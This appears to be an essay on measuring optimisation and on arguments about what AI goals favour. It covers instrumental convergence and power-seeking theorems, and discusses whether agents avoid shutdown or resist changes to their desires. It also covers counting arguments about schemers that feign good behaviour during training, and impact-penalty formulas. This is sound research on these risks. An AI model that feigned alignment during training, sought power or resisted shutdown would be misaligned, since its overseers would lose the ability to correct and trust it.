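Yudkowsky's score uses only the order of the outcomes. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. An obvious remedy is to weight each outcome by its utility above the worst outcome w, and ask what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over y at least as good as x ] / [ the same sum over all y ].

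Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves this score unchanged, as it should. But the formula fails in the three-outcome case that motivated it. The worst outcome has weight zero, so the other two always account for the whole sum, and the second best scores 0 bits however good it is.

The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the sum and scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with utility −1,000 changes the weights of the original three to 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, and raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits. Because these weights are nearly equal, the score is almost the same as Yudkowsky's original score, and the sizes of the utilities barely affect it.

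Alex Altair, another alignment researcher, tentatively suggested measuring the growth of expected utility in proportion to its current level. Here, this means dividing the gain in expected utility by the default expected utility. A rise from 2 to 3 scores 0.5. But if we add 8 to every utility, the rise is from 10 to 11 and scores only 0.1, although the agent's preferences are the same.

### An impossibility result

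Claude Shannon's measure of information follows from a few requirements that any such measure should meet. We can try the same approach with optimisation. The score should depend on the default distribution, the distribution that the agent's action produces, and the utility function. Six requirements look reasonable:

- Small changes in the distributions or the utilities change the score only slightly.
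- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
- The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
- An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- If an agent chooses at random between two actions, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities.

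With finitely many outcomes, any score that meets all six has the form

score = c × (expected utility of the action − default expected utility),

where c is positive and doesn't depend on the action. To see why, note that by the last requirement an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. Call the score of a single outcome v(x). By the fifth requirement, ranking actions by the average of v gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that v is the utility function with a new scale and zero point, and the fourth requirement puts the zero point at the default expected utility. (We have to exclude utility functions that value all outcomes equally. Shrinking a utility function towards a constant leaves its score unchanged until it becomes constant, when the score would suddenly drop to zero.)

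So the six requirements lead back to expected utility, with only the unit left to choose. They don't yield a new quantity as fruitful as Shannon's, but some units are useful. For example, the unit could be set by making c equal to 1 divided by the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution. The tidying robot then raises expected utility by about 45 standard deviations, and impossible outcomes don't affect the score.

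Yudkowsky's score avoids the result by breaking three of the requirements. It jumps when a worse outcome becomes exactly as good as the one achieved. It also gives credit for luck, so on a continuous outcome space an agent that changes nothing scores 1.44 bits on average. And it can give a higher average score to the action with lower expected utility. With equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best or the worst has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

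Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, proposes dropping the averaging requirement instead. His score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have produced at least as much expected utility as the agent did. A robot that tidies a room and also repaints it gets no credit for the paint if nobody cares about the colour. When an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the default level.

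Garrabrant measures disturbance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for distributions p and q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x)/q(x) ].

The divergence D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same, but it isn't a metric, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ. Garrabrant puts the default distribution first, and the order makes a large difference to the value for the tidying robot.

| Chance that the room ends up tidy | Yudkowsky's score, averaged | Garrabrant's score | Garrabrant's score with the order reversed |
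|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2,048 (no effect) | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5.5 | 0.99 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 11 | infinite | 11 |

In Garrabrant's order, an agent that rules out even one outcome that was possible under the default counts as disturbing the default infinitely. Reversing the order gives the robot that is certain to tidy a score of 11 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure, and still gives an ineffective robot a score of zero.

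In the reversed order, the smallest change from the default probabilities that reaches a given expected utility comes from multiplying each probability p(x) by e^(k·u(x)), for some k, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* calls this a *Boltzmann optimizer* and uses k as the measure of its optimising power. If a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, k = 10 raises the chance of a tidy room from 1 in 2,048 to 91 per cent. If the utilities were doubled, k = 5 would have the same effect, so k is meaningful only relative to a scale of utility.

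### Maximising utility as shortening a description

Wentworth connects optimisation with information in another way. The most efficient code for outcomes with probabilities q(x) uses about −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x, so common outcomes get short descriptions. He shows that every utility function on a finite outcome space corresponds to such a code. Define

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y) over all outcomes y.

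The description of x then has length log₂ Z − u(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, the action that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of the outcome's description.

For three outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2, Z is 7 and the descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so each unit of utility saves one bit. If we double the utilities, each step saves two bits, although the preferences haven't changed. Because the scale can be chosen freely, as Wentworth notes, his equivalence doesn't provide an absolute measure of optimisation, even though its unit is the bit.

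A world with a short description in this code need not be simple in the ordinary sense. In Wentworth's example, builders turn a pile of lumber into a house, and the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house. Someone who wanted an elaborately carved wall would need a code that gave plain walls longer descriptions than carved ones.

The expected description length is H(p) + D(p‖q), where p is the distribution that the action produces and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. (The post prints the divergence in the opposite order, as a reader pointed out.) If the agent can't change the entropy, it can reduce the expected description length only by making p more similar to q. Wentworth therefore describes a utility maximiser as trying to make the world look like a particular model.

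If the agent can choose any distribution, however, it won't copy the model. In the three-outcome example, matching q gives an average length of 1.38 bits, but guaranteeing the best outcome gives 0.81. Wentworth therefore adds variables that keep the entropy fixed. If an agent can decide a result by a coin or a die, we can suppose that both always land and include both in the outcome. The entropy is then the same whichever one the agent uses, and the code ignores the extra variables.

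With infinitely many outcomes, the construction works only if the total Z is finite. If the outcome is a number of paperclips and each paperclip adds 1 to utility, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which is infinite. Bounding utility doesn't help if we count outcomes equally, because even a constant utility gives an infinite total. Wentworth instead works with differences in description length. If we cap the number of paperclips at N, every description gets longer as N rises, but going from nine paperclips to ten always shortens the description by one bit. This is consistent, but q is no longer a probability distribution, and the differences in length are just the differences in utility.

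More generally, Z is the integral of 2^u under a base measure, and code lengths are relative to that measure. If the base measure is a probability distribution, any bounded utility function gives a finite Z. With an unbounded one, Z may be infinite even when expected utility is finite. Suppose that, for each n from 1 upwards, the outcome with n paperclips has probability 1/2ⁿ under the base measure and utility n². The expected utility is 6, but the terms of Z are 2^(n² − n), which grow without limit, so Z is infinite. Multiplying the utilities by a small positive number still leaves Z infinite, because any positive multiple of n² eventually outgrows n.

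### Systems that return to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any configuration in a *basin of attraction* towards a smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. This definition doesn't start from the improbability of a result. One example is a team of builders with materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it and still finish the house.

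Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so we don't need to separate an optimiser from the thing it optimises. A tree counts as an optimising system because it regrows after we cut off a branch, although no part of it optimises the rest. The definition excludes bouncing billiard balls, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Yudkowsky's score would still be high if the balls happened to stop in an arrangement that somebody badly wanted.

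In response to a counterexample from Daniel Filan, Flint also uses the definition to explain why a bottle with a cap isn't an optimising system. The cap keeps water molecules in a small region, which might look like optimisation, but nothing brings back a molecule placed outside the bottle. The basin of attraction is therefore no larger than the target.

The extent of the basin is easy to misjudge. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². A negative estimate leads to minus the square root of two, where the function has another minimum, and an estimate of exactly zero never moves. Flint therefore overstates the basin when he takes it to include every number the computer can store.

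Flint's definition needs some of the structure that expected utility theory lacks, though it doesn't need a default probability distribution. Saying that a system approaches its target requires a topology on its configurations. Flint measures robustness partly by the size of the disturbances that a system can absorb, which requires a metric. The target must also be small compared with the basin, and saying how small requires a measure. He uses such a comparison when he denies that the universe is an optimising system, or allows that it is an extremely weak one, because the disordered configurations it drifts towards already make up nearly all of the possible ones.

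A fixed target set also fits some goals badly. Flint describes a person trying to make money as part of an optimising system whose targets are high bank balances, and he notes that there is no upper limit. If every balance above a million dollars counted as a target, the definition would ignore the difference between two million and ten million. A review posted with the essay makes the same point about agents in general, for which outcomes are usually better or worse, not just hits or misses. The reviewer's main objection is that Flint leaves out learning. A bacterium and a runaway chemical reaction can both move the world towards a narrow set of states, but an intelligent agent can do so in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

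## Claims about what most utility functions favour

The last two sections covered measures on outcomes. Other arguments put a measure on utility functions, because nobody knows what a future AI agent will want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that staying alive, keeping its goals and gaining resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this *instrumental convergence*. To make the claim precise, we have to say what "almost any goal" means, and a neutral measure on goals is no easier to find than one on futures.

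### One ghost and two fruits

Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and his colleagues tried to avoid choosing a single distribution over goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), they take any reward function, rearrange its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each option.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain the method with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the utilities of the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

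| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six rearrangements, or 2/3, favour going right. With one outcome on the left, k on the right and no two utilities equal, there are (k + 1)! rearrangements. The left-hand outcome has the highest utility in k! of them. The share favouring the left is therefore k!/(k + 1)! = 1/(k + 1), and the share favouring the right is k/(k + 1). If some utilities are equal, the two directions may tie, but among the rearrangements without a tie, at least k favour the right for every one that favours the left.

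The result holds whichever utilities we start from, whether they are evenly spaced or all zero except one. But a share of the rearrangements is a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that Pac-Man's utilities are those in the first row, and spread the other 10 per cent evenly over the remaining five rows. The probability that he goes right is then 8 per cent, although 2/3 of the rearrangements favour going right.

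### From Pac-Man to a theorem

The general theorem covers agents that move among finitely many states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Each policy produces a pattern of how often the agent visits each state. Suppose that going right allows every pattern that going left allows, after some states are renamed, and that the agent can't reach the states on either side by another route. Then, for any beliefs about the rewards, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states make going right optimal as make going left optimal. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave offers only one pattern, so most rearrangements typically favour avoiding it.

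The paper also defines the *power* of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect.

Actions that lead to more power are not always more likely to be optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4, another leads to a state with power 2/3, and the first is not more likely to be optimal. Suppose, for example, that going north offers a choice of endings a, b and c, and going north-east offers d and e. Only endings carry rewards, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The best of three such rewards averages 3/4, and the best of two averages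 2/3. But if a third action reaches a and b sooner than going north does, an agent that slightly discounts later rewards goes north only when c is best, about one time in five, and goes north-east twice as often.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't require an optimal agent. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if, whenever its settings lead to the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of those settings leads to the larger set. If n such rearrangements are always available, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least n settings lead to the larger set for every one that leads to the smaller. A Pac-Man who picks one of the three endings at random meets the condition, but one who goes left regardless of his settings does not.

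### Splitting an outcome

The argument does not determine how finely to describe the outcomes. If m outcomes lie on the left and k on the right, and Pac-Man can choose any of them, the share of utility functions that favour the right is k/(m + k).

| What the description records | Left | Right | Share favouring right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Pac-Man gets fruit | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Which fruit he gets | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
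| Which fruit, and on which of 50 moves he eats it | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| Which fruit, and on which of 8 squares the ghost catches him | 8 | 2 | 20% |

Because the game is the same in every row, the permutation argument replaces a measure on goals with a list of outcomes, which has the same effect.

Turner and Tadepalli discuss a similar choice in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions. If rewards attach to actions, 4/5 of the rearrangements of the rewards favour something other than climbing down. If rewards instead attach to what is on the screen at the end, and the other four actions are fatal, most rearrangements favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more screens than a dead one.

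They also consider rewards that add up fixed values for keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rearranging these values can't make a positive one negative. If all four are positive, a player who can carry everything always has a reason to explore further. If all four are negative, no rearrangement gives the player a reason to leave the first room. In both cases, the sign of the values determines whether the player has a reason to explore, regardless of the number of screens.

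The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of a utility function favour entering it. Anyone who treats this as a prediction must also accept that developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, but that reply abandons counting states, so the count can no longer be used to predict that agents will avoid shutdown.

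The second reply is more plausible. A defender of the theorem could add that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that goals are usually about, such as who owns what and who is alive. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to care about, and counting states does not support it.

### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, models our ignorance with probabilities. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each of finitely many possible worlds. He makes three assumptions about how we should spread our probabilities over these numbers:

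- The expected number is the same for every world.
- A number is as likely to exceed this expectation by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

It follows that in a one-off choice between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one makes her rich and the other ruins her. But we can infer little from this about whether wealth is a useful means, because wealth is useful mainly for the later choices it allows, and a one-off choice has none. The third assumption is also stronger than it looks. It implies that if we learned that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, we would still have no idea what she thinks of a world with a million and one. With most goals that people can describe in a sentence, knowing how an agent values one of those worlds would help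 us predict how it values the other.

With three or more options, Sia favours those that leave less to chance. If the utilities of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, the spread in our estimate of an option's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P(w)²), where P(w) is the probability of world w if she takes that option. The square root is 1 for an option with a certain result and 1/2 for one with four equally likely results. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be the best and more likely to be the worst.

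Gallow's model gives the same answer as the permutation count in the original Pac-Man game, a 2/3 chance of going right. Suppose instead that being caught by the ghost has four equally likely versions and that Pac-Man can't choose between them. The chance that he goes right then rises to about 72 per cent. It approaches 75 per cent as the number of versions grows, because their average utility gets close to its expected value, and death is then best only if both fruits are worse than expected. If Pac-Man could choose between the versions, splitting death would make it more attractive instead of less.

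Gallow finds that when Sia makes a sequence of choices, she tends to prefer actions that leave her more choices later, and tends not to change her desires. Suppose she will choose between prizes a and b, and changing her desires would make her choose a. She then gets one particular world if she changes her desires, and the better of two others if she keeps them. If we have the same probabilities for how much she desires each of the three worlds, the chance that she keeps her desires is 2/3, as in the Pac-Man example.

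Gallow doesn't think these tendencies amount to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All but one of her plans begin with pulling the trigger, so she will probably pull it. In a reply to critics, Gallow adds that an agent that dies hasn't changed its desires, so a tendency not to change them is not a tendency to survive either.

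In "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow concludes that assuming a superintelligent AI's desires are random gives only weak support to the view that it would lead to catastrophe by default. But he doesn't estimate how likely Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent agent, is to face any particular decision. His Russian roulette example shows that keeping more choices open can conflict with surviving, but not that it often does.

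### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of goals than Gallow does. The distribution must be symmetric, so that every rearrangement of the utilities is equally likely. It must also give positive probability to every region of possible utility functions that has positive volume, and zero probability to utility functions that value all outcomes equally. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

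Tarsney defines power by the set of lotteries that an agent can bring about. If one position makes available every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the first position extends the set in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Survival counts as power under this definition if a living agent can produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information also counts, because an agent can always ignore it.

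These results also depend on what counts as an outcome. Gallow includes the agent's own choice in his description of a world, because Sia might dislike seizing power for its own sake. No lottery is then available from both positions, so neither position's set of lotteries contains the other's. We can still compare the sets after relabelling outcomes, but this shows only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. Tarsney acknowledges that agents might be averse to seeking power, but suggests that, if we know nothing about their goals, they are equally likely to be attracted to it.

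Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will do. His example works with three or more outcomes. With four, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

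| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy agent prefers the first position and the hard one prefers the second. A symmetric distribution may consist almost entirely of agents like the easy one, or almost entirely of agents like the hard one. We therefore can't infer from symmetry which position a random agent will probably choose, even with a fixed list of outcomes.

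*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no position is better for any agent. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than for agents that compete with many others.

Power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would give way to any suggestion, so each member has absolute power over the toppings. In a related objection to Turner's theorem, Thorstad argues that an agent could seek power to benefit humanity or save the whales, and that predicting a catastrophe would require showing that agents will probably want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower people. Tarsney replies in part that power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't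 give way. This seems right, but he leaves the conditions for this to later work.

### Counting schemers

A similar dispute concerns *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, discusses the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific goals would lead it to behave well sincerely.

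Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody argument. Suppose a neural network is trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and a function that gets all 992 right can give any answer to the rest. Almost every such function fails on new sums, so by the same reasoning the network should fail. But networks trained this way do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

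Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others. These networks had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not sample evenly from the functions that fit the data, and that counting arguments rely on the discredited principle of indifference. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

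The parody refutes a count of functions, but several commenters reply that we should count settings of the network's parameters instead, because simple functions correspond to more settings. Suppose a program is a string of 20 bits. A rule that takes 8 bits to write leaves 12 bits free, so 4,096 strings implement it. A rule that takes 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only four strings implement it. A random string is therefore 1,024 times as likely to implement the shorter rule. If we count this way, we should expect networks to often generalise well, as they do.

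One commenter argues that it also predicts schemers. A short program could contain an instruction to pursue a goal, followed by a slot filled with random bits, and few fillings would make the goal helpfulness. Belrose and Pope see a goal as only a convenient description of how a system behaves, and deny that networks have a separate slot for one. Developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts.

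Another commenter asks what the counting contributes once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess close to 0.6 is very probably right. Counting adds up the weights, which is useful only if we know roughly what they are. Neither side has measured them for the goals of an advanced AI.

### Does training make the count irrelevant?

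Thorstad argues that what an agent would do if its values were rearranged tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If these four values are rearranged among the four acts, a crime ranks highest in three quarters of the arrangements. Having several crimes to choose from does not make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He expects training to shape an intelligent AI's values in a similar way. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave moral reasons.

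The refusal shows that training gave the model a good grasp of what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, since a capable schemer would give the same answer.

Some people think the count still matters after training, mainly because agents with unintended goals might pass by pretending to have the intended one. Suppose that before training, unintended goals are together 1,000 times as probable as the intended goal. If agents with unintended goals are only 1/100,000 as likely to pass training as agents with the intended goal, then after training the intended goal is 100 times as probable as all the others combined. But if they pass just as often because they pretend, the odds remain 1,000 to 1 against the intended goal. Training reduces the importance of the initial count only to the extent that agents with unintended goals pass less often.

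In simple systems, training can often correct an unintended goal. A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. However, that agent could not pretend to have the intended goal. The commenter who defends the counting argument agrees that it provides negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme, and applies it only to more capable ones.

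Turner and Tadepalli, by contrast, expect advanced training to produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions, because better learning algorithms are more retargetable. An algorithm that can't find its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* will stay there whatever the reward, while a better one can learn to leave if the reward requires it. Their expectation may be correct, but developers don't pick reward functions at random, and the result doesn't show whether the ones they pick lead to power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli also note that power-seeking is no cause for concern if the AI is aligned with human interests.

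A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses random chords of a circle to argue that counts of goals have the same problem as the cube factory. A commenter answers that friendly goals would be rare under nearly every measure on goals, except those designed to favour them. The author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gives a biological analogy. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that a count is some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it resembles how developers train AI systems.

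## Distances between world states in penalties for side effects

If developers can't write down everything an AI agent should care about, they could try to discourage it from changing anything its task doesn't require. The hope, as Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency*, is that the agent will avoid drastic changes just because they are large. To achieve this, the developers subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the world the agent brings about and some baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's utility as

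U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They keep u bounded, so that success at the task can't make up for an unlimited impact. Their baseline is the world as it would probably be if nobody had switched the AI on.

### Counting displaced atoms

Arbital's *Low impact*, an online reference article, discusses a general distance between outcomes, with every moved atom contributing to that distance. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, and a robot that opens the window displaces many of them. A program that erases the only copy of a 256-bit encryption key changes at most 256 bits, but a hospital may lose all its patient records as a result. The physical distance is far greater for opening the window than for erasing the key.

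Armstrong and Levinstein point out that whatever the AI does or doesn't do changes where particles end up, and that these differences compound over time. Eventually, nearly every molecule in the air will be in a different place than it would have been, whether the AI opened a window or burned down the building, so both acts will get about the same enormous penalty. Giving more weight to the atoms that matter would require the developers to specify which ones those are, and they wanted a penalty because they couldn't list what matters.

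Comparing probabilities instead of particles reduces some of the sensitivity to chaotic effects. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the breakfast, and Alice wins a very close election. Nobody could have predicted this, so the breakfast hardly changed either candidate's chance of winning and counts as low impact. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a forum post, adds that we must estimate the probabilities with the AI on and off before subtracting one from the other. If switching on the AI moves a hurricane, but nobody can predict where, the chance of a hurricane in any given place stays the same.

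### A list of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein propose to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of them belong to the same *cell*. One of their penalties is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max over cells C of |P(C | AI on) − P(C | AI off)|.

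A small grid-world example, added here, shows how the formula works. A room is a three-by-three grid of squares with a vase on the centre square. A robot must get from the middle of the west side to the middle of the east side. It moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and breaks the vase if it enters the centre. The straight route takes two moves and the shortest detour takes four.

If the only variable is whether the vase is intact, R is 1 for the straight route and 0 for the detour. If the vase isn't on the list, R is 0 for both. Suppose a second variable is added, the place where a draught leaves a sheet of paper, with 100 equally likely places. The straight route then changes the probability of each combination of "intact" and a place from 0.01 to 0, and of each combination of "broken" and a place from 0 to 0.01. This reduces R for the straight route from 1 to 0.01, although the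 vase still breaks.

Armstrong and Levinstein expect that adding variables will make it harder for an AI to have a large impact unnoticed. With this formula, adding variables can make it easier, because the more cells there are, the less probability each one usually has. They mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. The forum post instead adds up the changes over all worlds, which gives 2 for a broken vase with or without the paper. But if the list includes the dust on the floor, and the robot's wheels leave tracks in it, the detour also scores 2. The post acknowledges that the chosen measurements might group together worlds we find very different, or separate worlds we consider practically identical.

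### States the agent can still reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) avoids the need to choose variables by measuring what the agent can still do. Let Reach(s, x) be the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state s to state x. (In another version, states that take longer to reach count for less.) A simple penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current state. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

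*Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0),

where s is the current state, b is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. It isn't a metric, because a broken vase is some distance from an intact baseline, while an intact vase is at distance zero from a broken one.

The nine-square room has 17 states. If the vase is intact, the robot can be on any of eight squares, and if it is broken, on any of nine. From an intact state, the robot can reach all 17 states, since it can break the vase later. After breaking it, the robot can reach only nine, so the distance is 8/17, or about 0.47. The detour keeps all 17 states reachable, so it incurs no penalty. If each move reduces the robot's reward by 1 and the penalty is applied once, the robot takes the detour when the penalty's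 weight is above 4.25.

The factor 1/|S| is a base measure that gives every state the same size. Suppose there are 100 vases, ignoring the robot's position. If a state records which vases are broken, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and each vase the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach. If a state records only how many vases are broken, there are 101 states, and each broken vase makes one more of them unreachable.

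| What a state records | Penalty for breaking one vase | Penalty for breaking all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Which vases are broken | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| How many vases are broken | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the penalty for breaking every vase is only about twice the penalty for breaking one, so an agent that has already broken ten has little reason to spare the rest. In the second row, each broken vase adds the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to make the penalty depend on how much the agent destroys, but how well it does so depends on the list of states. They also note that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback, which would give a different base measure that reflects what people care about.

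In large worlds an agent can rarely return to exactly the same state, so Krakovna and colleagues describe a version that gives partial credit for getting close. A state at distance δ from the target gets credit of e^(−δ), which is 1 at the target and about 0.37 at distance 1. This version requires choosing a distance between states, which was the original problem.

### Goals the agent can still achieve

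Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare what the agent could achieve for a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total discounted reward the agent could get for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty for the action is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

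where "nothing" means doing nothing for one step. The agent receives its task reward minus λ times this penalty. The numerator is a distance in a space with one dimension per goal.

Suppose the robot in the nine-square room has two auxiliary goals, each with a reward of 1 per step: having an intact vase and standing on the centre square. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 10. The robot's options at the start are:

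| First move | Best total for the vase goal | Best total for the centre goal | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 8.1 | 0 |
| North | 10 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| Into the centre | 1 | 9 | 9.9 |

Dividing by 18.1, the total for staying, gives a penalty of about 0.04 for going north and 0.55 for breaking the vase. Over the whole journey, the penalties add up to 0.18 for the detour and 0.64 for the straight route. Without the vase goal, they add up to 0.42 for the detour and 0.20 for the straight route, so the robot has an extra reason to break the vase. The penalties also depend on the units of each goal. The division cancels any factor that multiplies all the goals, but multiplying only the vase goal by 10 gives it more weight, even though the behaviour that best achieves it stays the same.

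Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals need not be related to what people want. They gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each goal, and in their grid worlds five such goals were enough. They suggest that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

Another explanation is the number of states. A very patient agent would go to the best state it can reach and stay there. Breaking the vase lowers what it can achieve only if the best of the 17 states has an intact vase, which has a probability of 8/17 for a random goal. The chance that this is true of none of five random goals is (9/17)⁵, or about 4 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the states had an intact vase, that chance would be 95 per cent. Drawing goals at random therefore still depends on a base measure, because giving every listed state a random reward treats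 the states alike. Turner told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that when he wrote the 2019 paper he had no formal explanation of why random goals work, and that he began his research on power-seeking to find one. He also said that in later experiments in larger environments, a single uninformative goal was enough.

### What the agent is compared with

A distance needs two ends, and the choice of baseline can matter as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

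- The starting state, in which the agent began.
- Inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The agents trained for 10,000 episodes in small grid worlds, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the best behaviour, and 0 means the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent.

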